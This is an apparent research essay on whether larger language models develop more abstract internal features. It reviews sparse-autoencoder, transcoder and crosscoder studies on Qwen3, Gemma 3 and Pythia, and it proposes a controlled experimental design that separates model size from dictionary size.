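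These results don't depend on a dictionary, so they can't be artifacts of dictionary size, sparsity or SAE training. They show that behavior changes with model size but not what changes inside the models.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features in the models' transcoders. They counted a feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten strongest examples. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activate other features that promote "an".

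They then set these features to zero in cases the model had got right, which made it less likely to choose the correct article, but only in the "an" cases. Multiplying the features by five in cases the model had got wrong sharply raised the probability of "an". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not have this benefit. Boosting the features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these weaker models have features that can produce the right answer but often don't activate them enough.

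Every transcoder has 163,840 features, so the expansion factor falls as the models get wider.

| Model | Layers | Activation dimension | Expansion factor | Active planning features in "an" cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 160 | Very few |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 80 | Very few |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 2,560 | 64 | Many when right, fewer when wrong |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 4,096 | 40 | Many when right, fewer when wrong |
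| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 32 | Many in both cases |

The smallest model's dictionary is five times as large as the 14B model's, relative to activation dimension. This probably weakened the reported trend. A feature for one word, such as "accountant", is narrow, and larger dictionaries tend to add narrow features, so the 0.6B model's transcoders should have been more likely to include such features. Yet few of them were active. The 14B model would need 819,200 features per layer to match the 0.6B model's expansion factor, and the gap between the two models might then be wider.

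Two other differences could inflate the count for larger models. Each layer has its own transcoder, so a model with 40 layers has more chances than a model with 28 to have a feature for the same word. L0 may also differ, because these transcoders don't fix the number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen don't give an L0 for each model when they describe the transcoders. If more features are active on each token in the 14B model, more of them will meet the definition of a planning feature. But neither difference can explain why the 4B and 8B models have fewer active planning features when they answer incorrectly, because that comparison is between answers from the same model, using the same transcoders.

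The 4B and 8B models are the best pair for isolating the effect of parameter count, because they match in depth and in the amount of pre-training text. Accuracy in the singular "is" cases rises from slightly below chance at 4B to perfect at 8B. However, this jump also seems to depend on post-training. When Hanna and Ameisen tested the base models, which have had only pre-training, none up to 14B reached high accuracy in these cases. By contrast, post-training probably didn't create the trend for "an", since the base models from 1.7B upward did slightly better than the post-trained ones.

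More planning doesn't necessarily mean more abstract features, though. The planning features appear to represent the word itself, and they also fire on ordinary mentions of it. A small model could have an equally general "accountant" feature but not activate it early enough. In the Spanish version of the task, where models choose between "el" and "la", the planning features fire on the English word for the noun, which hints at abstraction. But there were few of these features, and changing their activity had little effect.

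The evidence for planning over longer distances is much weaker. Given the first line of a couplet, Qwen3 14B wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but with the boost still on, the models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. The models therefore planned the rhyme in advance (forward planning) but showed little sign of choosing the earlier words to suit it (backward planning).

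Larger models did somewhat better when the planned phrase was short. In some couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the word appeared. When the researchers boosted such features in the openings of simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even with the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and had a suitable lead-in.

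### Serbian sentences in Gemma 3

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* measures something closer to abstraction. It uses 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, each written in English, in Russian and in both Serbian alphabets. Each version has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for 3,600 texts in total.

Researchers can use these texts to vary script, language or wording one at a time. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it share only their meaning, so features that fire on both are good candidates for abstract ones.

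The main pattern was the same in Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features. Feature overlap was higher when only the script changed than when the language changed, and texts that shared only their meaning overlapped well above the baseline for unrelated sentences. That baseline was nearly identical in the three models, so differences in chance overlap are unlikely to hide a trend across model sizes.

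The study reports no trend in overlap with model size. This is only weak evidence that no trend exists, because the comparison was meant to check that the pattern holds at other sizes. The results for the smaller models appear as curves, without averages, and the 1B curves are noisier. However, Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* found that overlap between the two Serbian alphabets rose with model size.

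The dictionary checks have a similar limit, because neither was run on the 1B model. On the 27B model, the order of the conditions and the shape of the curves stayed almost the same with a dictionary of 262,144 features, and also with denser SAEs of the original size. This is good reason to trust the pattern within the 27B model, but it doesn't establish whether a difference between the two models would survive a change of dictionary.

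A size trend does appear in the second half of the study, although the paper doesn't present it as one. This part takes features that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic label describes a meaning, and counts how often the same feature fails to fire on the Serbian version. The four layers tested are at almost the same relative depths in every model. The table shows the share of misses, averaged over the two Serbian alphabets, with all the labels produced by the same model.

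| Relative depth | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| 50% | 36% | 20% | 22% |
| About 65% | 37% | 26% | 22% |
| About 85% | 54% | 33% | 26% |

In later layers, features that work in English and Russian are more likely to also work in Serbian if the model is larger. At 85% of depth, the 95% confidence interval for the share of these features that fail in Serbian is 43% to 67% for the 1B model and 30% to 36% for the 12B. The difference between the 12B and 27B models is less certain. At 25% of depth, the 1B model has the fewest failures, so studying only early layers would have suggested the opposite trend.

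More abstract features in larger models would explain the late-layer result, but there are two other plausible explanations. The first is training data, since Google trained the 27B model on seven times as much text as the 1B. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* cites figures that put Serbian at roughly 0.2% of web pages. If its share of the training text was similar, the 1B model saw about 4 billion tokens of Serbian and the 27B about 28 billion. At 85% of depth, misses on English paraphrases don't fall with size (6%, 10% and 8%), and misses on the original Russian sentences barely change (14%, 14% and 13%). The improvement is specific to Serbian, the language with the least training text, which fits this explanation well.

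The second is the dictionary, which has 16,384 features for both models, so the expansion factor is 14.2 for the 1B model and 3.0 for the 27B. The smaller model's dictionary has more room to split a feature by language, and each such split can produce misses in Serbian. In the Qwen3 study, the same kind of mismatch probably made the size trend look weaker, because narrow features raise a model's score there. Here they lower it, so the mismatch could make the trend look stronger. The check with a larger dictionary on the 27B model could have tested this, but it covered only overlap, not misses.

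### What Gemma Scope 2 makes possible

Researchers can now address this second explanation without training new SAEs, because Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3. Recent studies have together used its dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 features on all five. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* used the smallest dictionary at every layer of the three models it compared, but automatic labels were available at only four layers of the 27B model.

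With three dictionary sizes, researchers can compare models at either the same number of features or the same expansion factor. The table gives the expansion factor for each combination of model and dictionary size.

| Model | Activation dimension | 16,384 features | 65,536 features | 262,144 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 25.6 | 102.4 | 409.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 14.2 | 56.9 | 227.6 |
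| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 6.4 | 25.6 | 102.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 4.3 | 17.1 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 48.8 |

The 270M model with 16,384 features has the same expansion factor as the 4B model with 65,536. The 1B model with 16,384 features and the 27B model with 65,536 are also close, at 14.2 and 12.2. Repeating the Serbian test on the 27B model with 65,536 features would therefore show whether its advantage over the 1B model depends on a coarser dictionary. If the 27B model's misses rose to around 50% in its later layers, the dictionary would explain most of the gap. If they stayed near 26%, the training data and the parameters would be the main remaining explanations.

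Gemma Scope 2 can't separate those two, since every comparison between sizes of Gemma 3 also compares different amounts of training text.

### Finding the same features in two models

Another approach is to check whether a small model's features reappear in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, using 32,768 features for each. It also compares 2B models from the first two generations of Gemma, using 16,384 features for each. The Gemma pair is useful for comparing generations, but only the Pythia pair differs much in size.

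Lan and colleagues ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They then compared how the features are arranged in each model, because each model has its own coordinates and the directions of paired features can't be compared directly. Their main measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), finds the directions in the two spaces along which the paired features line up best and averages the correlations. With a second measure, they checked whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs at random.

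Matched features were more similar than shuffled ones for nearly every pair of layers after the first, and the middle layers were the most similar. Features for related concepts often had especially similar arrangements. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For countries, the scores were 0.72 and 0.14. Results for the two Gemma models were less consistent. Their score for countries was only 0.39, not significantly above the shuffled average. The second measure generally gave much lower scores, so the relations between individual features are less similar across models than the overall arrangement is.

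These results suggest that models of different sizes organize some of the same concepts in similar ways. They don't show which model has more abstract features, because a similarity score is the same in both directions. The filtering also favors features tied to particular words. Lan and colleagues kept a pair of features only if the two shared at least one of their five strongest tokens. Two features that represent the same idea could easily fail that test if the idea can be worded in many ways.

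For their main results, they also removed cases where several features of the smaller model matched a single feature of the larger one. Those cases might show that the larger model has one general feature where the smaller has several specific ones. But the difference in dictionaries could produce the same result, since the expansion factor is 64 for Pythia-70M and only 43 for Pythia-160M. Some of the matches may also be poor, because the method pairs every feature even when the other model has no real counterpart.

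### Distillation and the mix of languages

The amount of training text is the most obvious difference within the Gemma families, but distillation also matters. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities, which carry more information than the text. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, the text might contain only "an", while the larger model might give "an" a probability of 70% and "a" 20%. A small model could learn distinctions from these probabilities that it would not have learned from the text alone. Distillation may therefore make small models resemble large ones and hide part of the effect of parameter count.

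How much this matters depends on the family. Google used distillation for only some sizes of Gemma 2 but for every size of Gemma 3, so Gemma 3 doesn't have that difference between sizes. Alibaba used it after pre-training for all five Qwen3 models with transcoders in the planning study, but not for the 32B model. This makes the five more comparable with one another than with the 32B, although a larger student may learn more from the same teacher. The base models avoid the problem, which is another reason to give more weight to the "an" result than to the "is" result.

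The languages in the training text matter most for translation tests. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* varied their proportions. The researchers trained models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They also trained a model with no English. All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of the five languages. The researchers trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language as well, so that the dictionaries wouldn't favor the dominant language.

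Each feature received a multilingual score based on how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. The score runs from 0, for a feature that fires in only one language, to 1, for a feature that fires equally in all five. A feature that fires equally in two languages and no others would score 0.43. Scores peaked in the middle layers in every mixture, and the model without English had the same peak, at layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't seem to require a dominant language, or English in particular.

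However, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text increased. The models had the same number of parameters and dictionary size, so the language mix alone caused the change. A 7-point gap between a small and a large model would therefore be weak evidence for an effect of parameters unless both had trained on the same mix. The more than twofold gap that Anthropic describes for Haiku is much larger, although its measure is different. The experiment also didn't include very rare languages. Even in the 90% English mixture, each of the other languages made up 2.5% of the text, more than ten times Serbian's share of web pages.

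*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* also includes smaller models, with 4 layers and about 69 million parameters. These have the same activation dimension (768) and number of features per layer (24,576) as the 12-layer models, so dictionary size and expansion factor both match, as they do in few other comparisons between model sizes. In the 4-layer models, multilingual scores were similar at every layer, with no peak in the middle. The researchers suggest that the peak requires a minimum model size.

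That may be right, but the smaller models trained on simple children's stories and the larger ones on web pages, and each model's training length was proportional to its parameter count. A model with only four layers also has little room for separate early, middle and late stages. The result is therefore better evidence about the combined effect of depth and training text than about the effect of parameter count. An existing 1B model from Meta had the peak even though its transcoder's expansion factor was only about 4, compared with 32 for the others. This suggests that the peak doesn't depend on a large dictionary.

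### Why Pythia is cleaner, and what it can't show

Pythia avoids most of these training confounds. Its models were trained on the same text in the same order, with no distillation or later fine-tuning. Some pairs also have the same number of layers. The 2.8B and 6.9B models, for example, both have 32, so they differ mainly in width, and researchers can compare them layer by layer without having to match layers by relative depth.

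However, training every Pythia model on the same amount of data, about 300 billion tokens, gives the larger models fewer tokens per parameter. The 70M model gets more than 4,000, while the 12B, the largest, gets only about 25. The larger models are therefore further from the best performance they could reach with more data. If they turned out to have no more abstract features than the small ones, this could be because they hadn't trained long enough to develop them.

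Pythia is also old and small by current standards. The research group EleutherAI released it in 2023, and its training text is less than 1% of what Alibaba used for each Qwen3 model. The more demanding behavior that researchers want to explain may not occur in it at all, since even Qwen3 14B shows little planning in couplets. Its training text is also mostly English, so translation overlap, the most common measure of abstraction, would mainly test languages that the models handle poorly. Paraphrases and English-language concepts would suit Pythia better, but the results might not carry over to the multilingual models that prompted the claim about size.

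## What a controlled comparison would look like

Existing comparisons between model sizes usually use one dictionary per model, or vary dictionary size on only one model. In a controlled comparison, researchers would train dictionaries of several sizes on every model, so that they could estimate the effects of model size and dictionary size separately. They would first have to decide what to hold equal across the models.

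### What should be equal

The simplest control is to give both models dictionaries of the same size, such as 65,536 features. If the larger model then scores higher, its features are more general at that dictionary size, but the concepts it represents may be no more abstract on average. It may just represent more of them, so that the dictionary covers a smaller share. That share would probably be the most common concepts, which tend to be general. A higher score for the larger model is therefore fairly weak evidence that abstraction rises with model size. Finding no increase would be more informative, because this bias favors the larger model.

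If the two models' dictionaries have the same expansion factor, their sizes are proportional to the models' activation dimensions. A positive result would mean that the larger model's features are more general even with a proportionally larger dictionary. Scaling the dictionary this way is the right correction only if the number of concepts also grows in proportion to the activation dimension. Under the superposition hypothesis, that number could grow much faster.

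Matching the dictionaries on reconstruction quality comes closest to testing the claim about the models themselves, since both dictionaries then explain the same share of the variance. A positive result would mean that the larger model's dictionary contains more general features than an equally complete dictionary for the smaller model. The weakness is that the unexplained variance may consist of rare concepts in one model and noise or curved structure in the other.

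Researchers could also give each model its compute-optimal dictionary, the one with the lowest loss for a given training budget. A positive result would show that people who use the method well find more abstract features in larger models, but not how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the autoencoder. The result would also depend on how researchers set the budgets. Equal budgets would leave the larger model with a smaller or less thoroughly trained dictionary, because each training token takes more compute in a larger model. Budgets proportional to pre-training compute could give it a far larger dictionary.

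For a claim about models, equal reconstruction quality therefore seems the best primary comparison, with the others reported alongside it.

### The grid and its cost

A reasonable grid has four models, four dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three random seeds, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 autoencoders at each depth. Training at three relative depths, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each model, brings the total to 432. The same autoencoders can be used to compare the models at equal dictionary size, equal expansion factor and equal reconstruction. Only the compute-optimal comparison needs extra runs, with different training lengths.

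The Pythia models suit this design because they share training text and include pairs with equal depth, 410M with 1.4B and 2.8B with 6.9B. The dictionaries could have 4,096, 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 features, with an L0 of 32, 64 or 128. Every autoencoder should be of the same type and trained on the same text for the same number of tokens.

A university group could run this comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. Their dictionaries had 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. At that rate, training 144 autoencoders would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, and training 432 would take about 5,200. Training would take longer for the largest dictionaries in the grid and less time for the smallest.

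Training length affects the compute required more than anything else. The full grid would take about 83,000 GPU-hours if each SAE were trained on 8 billion tokens, as in the Pythia-160M seed experiment. Researchers could train a few of the largest dictionaries for longer and check whether the abstraction score changes before doing the same for the rest. They could also replace the separate SAEs for each sparsity level with a single SAE that works at many values of *k*, like the one for Gemma 2 2B, which would reduce the 144 training runs to 48.

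The texts for the abstraction score also have to be the same for every model. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* comes with a public set that would work. Native speakers checked its paraphrases, accepting 96% of the English ones and 71% of the Serbian ones unchanged and correcting the rest. The English sentences average 26 tokens and the Serbian Cyrillic versions 45, but with the paper's last-token rule, differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between the Serbian scripts. For Pythia, the English paraphrases are the most useful part of the set.

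### A worked example

In an invented example, researchers measure these abstraction scores for a small and a large model:

| | 16K features | 65K features | 262K features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Large model | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The large model scores 0.06 higher than the small one at every dictionary size, but a study with only one dictionary per model could report a very different gap. If it compared the large model at 16K with the small one at 262K, the gap would be 0.18, three times as large. If it compared the large model at 262K with the small one at 16K, the gap would be −0.06, and the small model would look more abstract.

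Whether 0.06 is the true gap depends on what should be equal between the two models. Suppose the large model's activations are four times as wide as the small model's, as they are in Pythia 6.9B compared with the 410M model. At an equal expansion factor, the small model's 16K dictionary corresponds to the large model's 65K dictionary. Both score 0.40, so the gap is zero. Now suppose the large model is harder to reconstruct and needs a 262K dictionary to explain as much variance as the small model's 16K dictionary. At equal reconstruction quality, the gap is then −0.06.

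| Held equal | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 65K: 0.34 | 65K: 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Expansion factor | 16K: 0.40 | 65K: 0.40 | 0 |
| Reconstruction quality | 16K: 0.40 | 262K: 0.34 | −0.06 |

The same six scores therefore show a rise, no change or a fall, depending on the comparison. Researchers who choose the comparison after seeing the results could report any of the three.

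### Fitting the effects and their interaction

A simple regression summarizes the grid. Let *m* be 0 for the small model and 1 for the large one, and let *w* be the number of fourfold steps in dictionary size above 16K, so that *w* is 0, 1 or 2:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 w + \beta_3\,m\,w$$

In the example, β₀ is 0.40, the small model's score at 16K. The effect of model size, β₁, is 0.06, and the effect of each fourfold increase in dictionary size, β₂, is −0.06. The interaction β₃ is zero because the two lines are parallel.

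If the large model had instead scored 0.46, 0.34 and 0.22, the lines would cross at 65K and β₃ would be −0.06. The large model's features would look more abstract than the small model's with a small dictionary and less abstract with a large one, so the average gap would be zero even though the models differed at both sizes. This could happen if the large model had both broader general concepts and more detail below them, which only a large dictionary can separate.

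The autoencoders could also cause the lines to cross. Peng and colleagues found that general features returned when they allowed more active features, so researchers should check whether the lines still cross at every L0. They should also plot the scores against the number of alive features, in case many of the large model's features are dead.

With three seeds per dictionary and a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, the gap at one dictionary size has a standard error of about 0.024. Averaging over the three sizes reduces this to 0.014, so a gap of 0.06 would be easy to detect. The interaction has a standard error of about 0.017, so the grid could detect the crossing above, but probably not a difference in slope of 0.02.

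For the full grid, the regression can use the logarithm of parameter count, *N*, with terms for sparsity and depth:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log N + \beta_2\log F + \beta_3(\log N)(\log F) + \beta_4\log L_0 + \beta_5(\log F)(\log L_0) + h_N(r) + \varepsilon$$

Here *h*ₙ(*r*) is each model's own curve over relative depth *r*, with its average set to zero so that it doesn't absorb the effect of model size. The β₅ term lets the effect of dictionary size depend on L0, and ε is random error. Researchers should measure log *F* from the middle of the grid, because β₁ would otherwise describe a dictionary with a single feature.

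The 432 autoencoders come from only four language models. More seeds make each model's score more precise, but they don't show how much two separately trained models of the same size would differ. Treating all 432 scores as independent evidence about model size would therefore make the result look far more certain than it is. It would be encouraging if the four models' scores followed the order of their sizes, but it wouldn't be conclusive. Adding a second model family would help more than adding a fourth seed.

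### More concepts or more abstract ones

Two explanations could account for the parallel lines in the example. The large model's features may be more general, which raises its line by 0.06. Or the large model may have more concepts at the same level of abstraction and need a dictionary four times as large to divide them equally finely. Its line would then be the small model's line moved one step to the right, which gives exactly the same scores as the first explanation.

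Very large dictionaries could separate these explanations if the lines eventually level off. If both models level off at 0.25, the large one just needs more features to get there. If the small model levels off at 0.25 and the large one at 0.31, the difference remains even when the dictionaries have room for the extra concepts. The lines may not level off, however, because an average can keep falling as narrow features accumulate.

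Testing models on a fixed list of concepts avoids part of the problem, because new narrow features don't automatically lower the score. Researchers could choose 200 general concepts and 200 specific ones in advance, label a set of texts for each, and find the feature that tracks each concept best. Peng and colleagues used this method for their known hierarchies, choosing the feature and its threshold on one set of examples and scoring it on another. If the larger model improves mostly on specific concepts, it represents more of them, whereas improvement mostly on general concepts, even at equal reconstruction quality, would support a rise in abstraction.

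### Random models as a placebo

Some of the gap might appear even if neither model had learned anything. To test this, researchers can repeat part of the experiment on copies of the models with random weights.

Heap and colleagues made such copies of Pythia models by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings. They also used the models' weights from before training. On standard SAE measures, the copies that matched the trained weights' mean and variance generally resembled the trained models more closely than the copies with pre-training weights did, so they are a stricter control. Keeping the trained embeddings makes the control stricter still, because the embeddings may already place related words near each other.

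The placebo-adjusted effect is the difference between the trained models minus the difference between their random copies. If the trained models differ by 0.06 and the random copies by 0.04, only 0.02 can be attributed to learning. Heap and colleagues found that automatic interpretability scores were relatively low for the random 70M model, but closer to the trained model's scores at 6.9B. An interpretability score that rises with model size could therefore fall with size after adjustment.

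The random-model placebo would probably need only one sparsity level and one seed, adding 16 autoencoders per depth. Researchers should match these autoencoders on L0 or variance explained rather than on their effect on predictions, because a random model's predictions are already useless.

The subtraction works only if artifacts affect trained and random models equally, and they may not. For example, a random model hasn't learned that every dog is a pet, so its dictionary won't show the absorption that this hierarchy can cause in a trained model's dictionary. If the gap disappears after adjustment, that is a strong warning that it was an artifact, but it could still be one even if it survives.

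Korznikov and colleagues use a different control, which keeps the trained language model but restricts the autoencoder. In one version, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values. In another, they must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. If they also reproduce the gap between model sizes, the gap doesn't depend on the decoder directions that an ordinary SAE learns. It could still reflect a real difference in the activations, since the rest of the SAE learns from them.

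### Synthetic models with a known answer

Researchers don't know which concepts a real model's activations contain, so they also need artificial activations built from known concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built 3,200 concepts into a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 features and the right L0. When some concepts were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the concepts, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

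Heap and colleagues report near-perfect recovery in a toy experiment with enough features and a well-chosen sparsity penalty. The task may have been relatively easy, since Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier toy studies typically had only about twice as many concepts as dimensions. Real dictionaries are usually closer to the harder case, with more concepts per dimension, so two dictionaries with equal reconstruction quality don't necessarily recover equal shares of the concepts.

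These synthetic concepts have no hierarchy, so they can't be used to test abstraction. Researchers could create a "small model" with 2,000 concepts in 100 dimensions and a "large model" with 8,000 in 200. In both, every general concept would have four specific ones below it, so 20% of the concepts would be general and the analysis should find no difference in abstraction. If it finds the large model more abstract, the size of the difference shows how much dictionary effects alone can distort the result. A second version, in which 30% of the large model's concepts are general, would test whether the analysis can detect a real difference.

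### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is an autoencoder with a single dictionary for two or more models. It reads both models' activations on the same text, computes one set of feature activities, and reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder. Each feature *i* therefore has a direction in model A and another in model B. Their relative lengths show which model uses the feature:

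$$R_i = \frac{|\mathbf{d}_i^A|}{|\mathbf{d}_i^A| + |\mathbf{d}_i^B|}$$

A value near 1 suggests a feature found only in A, and a value near 0.5 suggests a shared one. Researchers could apply a crosscoder to a small and a large model and test whether the features found only in the large one are more general than the shared ones. They wouldn't have to match two dictionaries, but crosscoders have other problems.

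The sparsity penalty can create false differences between models. In a standard crosscoder, the penalty on a feature grows with the lengths of its directions in both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this penalty tends to make those lengths differ. A concept that both models represent can then appear to exist in only one, because its direction in the other has shrunk or because separate features represent it there. For this reason, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK instead of the penalty.

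The shared objective creates the opposite bias. Crosscoders tend to learn shared features first, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models lowers the loss more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) confirmed this on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially with small dictionaries, but usually also labeled more shared concepts as exclusive. The researchers also choose how many features to reserve (5% in their main comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B), so that number can't show how many extra concepts a larger model has.

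A shared dictionary can also fit one model much better than another. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder on four models of about 1 billion parameters each. It explained 68% to 69% of the variance in three of them but only 23% in Gemma 3, while Gemma 3's own SAE explained 87%. If a shared dictionary fit the larger model this poorly in a size comparison, most of that model's concepts would be missing from it.

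SharedSAE explains 82% of the variance in Gemma 3's activations. It uses a separate encoder and decoder for each model and puts the models' activations on a common scale before selecting which features are active. In half of the training steps, it selects features using only one model's activations, so researchers can later run the dictionary on one model at a time. Running the models separately matters because joint selection makes features fire together by construction. When features were selected separately for each model, the method that had shown the strongest agreement under joint selection showed less agreement than SharedSAE.

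SharedSAE could allow an unusually direct test because it uses one dictionary for both models. Researchers could run the small and the large model separately on an English paragraph and its translation, and check which shared features fire on each text. If a feature fires on both languages in the large model but only on English in the small one, dictionary size can't explain the difference. Ognev and colleagues haven't tested models of very different sizes, so it is unclear whether one dictionary can work equally well for both.

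To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model without relying on the dictionary, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate the feature's direction, steered both models with it, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the resulting behavior was. If a "large-only" feature has the same effect in the small model, it probably isn't exclusive. A failed transfer is weaker evidence that the feature is exclusive, because the linear map may be poor.

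### Tests without a dictionary

Researchers can also measure generality directly from the activations. One way is to train a linear probe to recognize a property such as negation in English sentences and then test it on French ones. The share of its performance that carries over is

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{accuracy in French} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy in English} - \text{chance}}$$

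If guessing is right 50% of the time, a probe that is right 90% of the time in English and 80% in French has a transfer of 0.75. Wider models give a probe more numbers to work with, so researchers should reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions and train each probe on the same number of examples.

Another test compares raw activations. For each of 300 English sentences, researchers find which of 300 Russian sentences has the most similar activations and count how often it is the translation. Random guessing would succeed once in 300 tries, whatever the model's width. Researchers should first subtract each language's average activation, because a large constant difference between the languages could hide shared meaning.

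If these scores rise with model size, the rise doesn't come from an autoencoder, though it might still come from training data. They also don't show whether a model has a few very general features or many moderately general ones. They are most useful when they disagree with the SAE results. A gap between models that appears only in the dictionaries may be an artifact of the SAEs. If the gap appears only in the raw activations, that suggests splitting or absorption is hiding it in the dictionaries.

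### Causal tests of generality

To test whether features affect a model's output when they fire, researchers could draw a random sample of features from each model, set each one to zero, and measure how much the output changes. Dividing the effect in new contexts by the effect in the feature's usual contexts would give a causal measure of generality. Setting features to zero also avoids having to choose a steering strength.

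Hanna and Ameisen used another control that would be useful here, besides their comparison with random features. They changed the planning features in Qwen3 while holding all other features fixed, so the planning features could affect the output only directly. Suppressing them then did much less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped, so the planning features work largely through other features.

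A feature that directly promotes the English word "large" may have a strong effect in English and none in French, even if the model also has a general concept of size. A feature for the general concept is more likely to act through later features that promote the right word in each language. Measuring both direct effects and effects through later features would help to distinguish general features from word-specific ones.

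### What open models allow, and what closed developers would have to disclose

Researchers can run every part of this experiment on Pythia, including the random copies and the causal tests. Gemma 3 would extend it to more capable multilingual models, and Gemma Scope 2 already provides many of the dictionaries, although testing new seeds would require training more. Qwen3 and its public transcoders suit the causal tests. The main limitation is that no open model family has very large, modern members that were all trained on the same data without distillation.

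Outside researchers can't run the experiment on Claude, but Anthropic could make its own comparison much easier to judge without releasing any weights. It would have to disclose the ratios of the two models' parameter counts and activation dimensions, how many layers each model has, and how much text in each language they trained on. It would also have to report each transcoder's number of alive features per layer, L0, reconstruction error and training tokens. A graph of translation overlap against dictionary size for both models, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, would be more informative than any single number. Anthropic could also publish probe-transfer scores and results for random copies, neither of which would reveal much about how it builds its models.

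### Possible outcomes

| Outcome | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The larger model scores higher at equal size, expansion factor and reconstruction quality; random copies show no such gap, and probes and causal tests agree | Larger models in this family have more abstract features. If training data also match, parameter count is the likely cause, though width or depth may be responsible |
| The larger model scores higher at equal size, but the gap disappears at equal reconstruction quality, and its gains on the fixed list are mostly specific concepts | Larger models represent more concepts at the same level of abstraction |
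| The lines cross as dictionaries grow, at every L0 | The ranking depends on how finely the dictionary divides the model, so there is no single answer |
| The lines cross only at low L0 | The autoencoders probably allow too few active features |
| Random copies show a gap of the same size | The gap doesn't show that larger models learn more abstract concepts |
| The dictionaries show a gap, but probes, raw activations and causal tests don't | The gap probably comes from the autoencoders or the abstraction score |
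| Probes and causal tests show a gap, but the dictionaries don't | Abstraction probably rises, and splitting or absorption hides it |
| The gap appears at one relative depth but not in the average over all layers | The models have similar features at different depths |
| The gap appears in Gemma 3 but not in Pythia | Training data, distillation or other differences between the families may be responsible |
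| No test shows a gap, although the same analysis detects a real difference in synthetic models | Any effect of model size is probably smaller than the experiment can detect |
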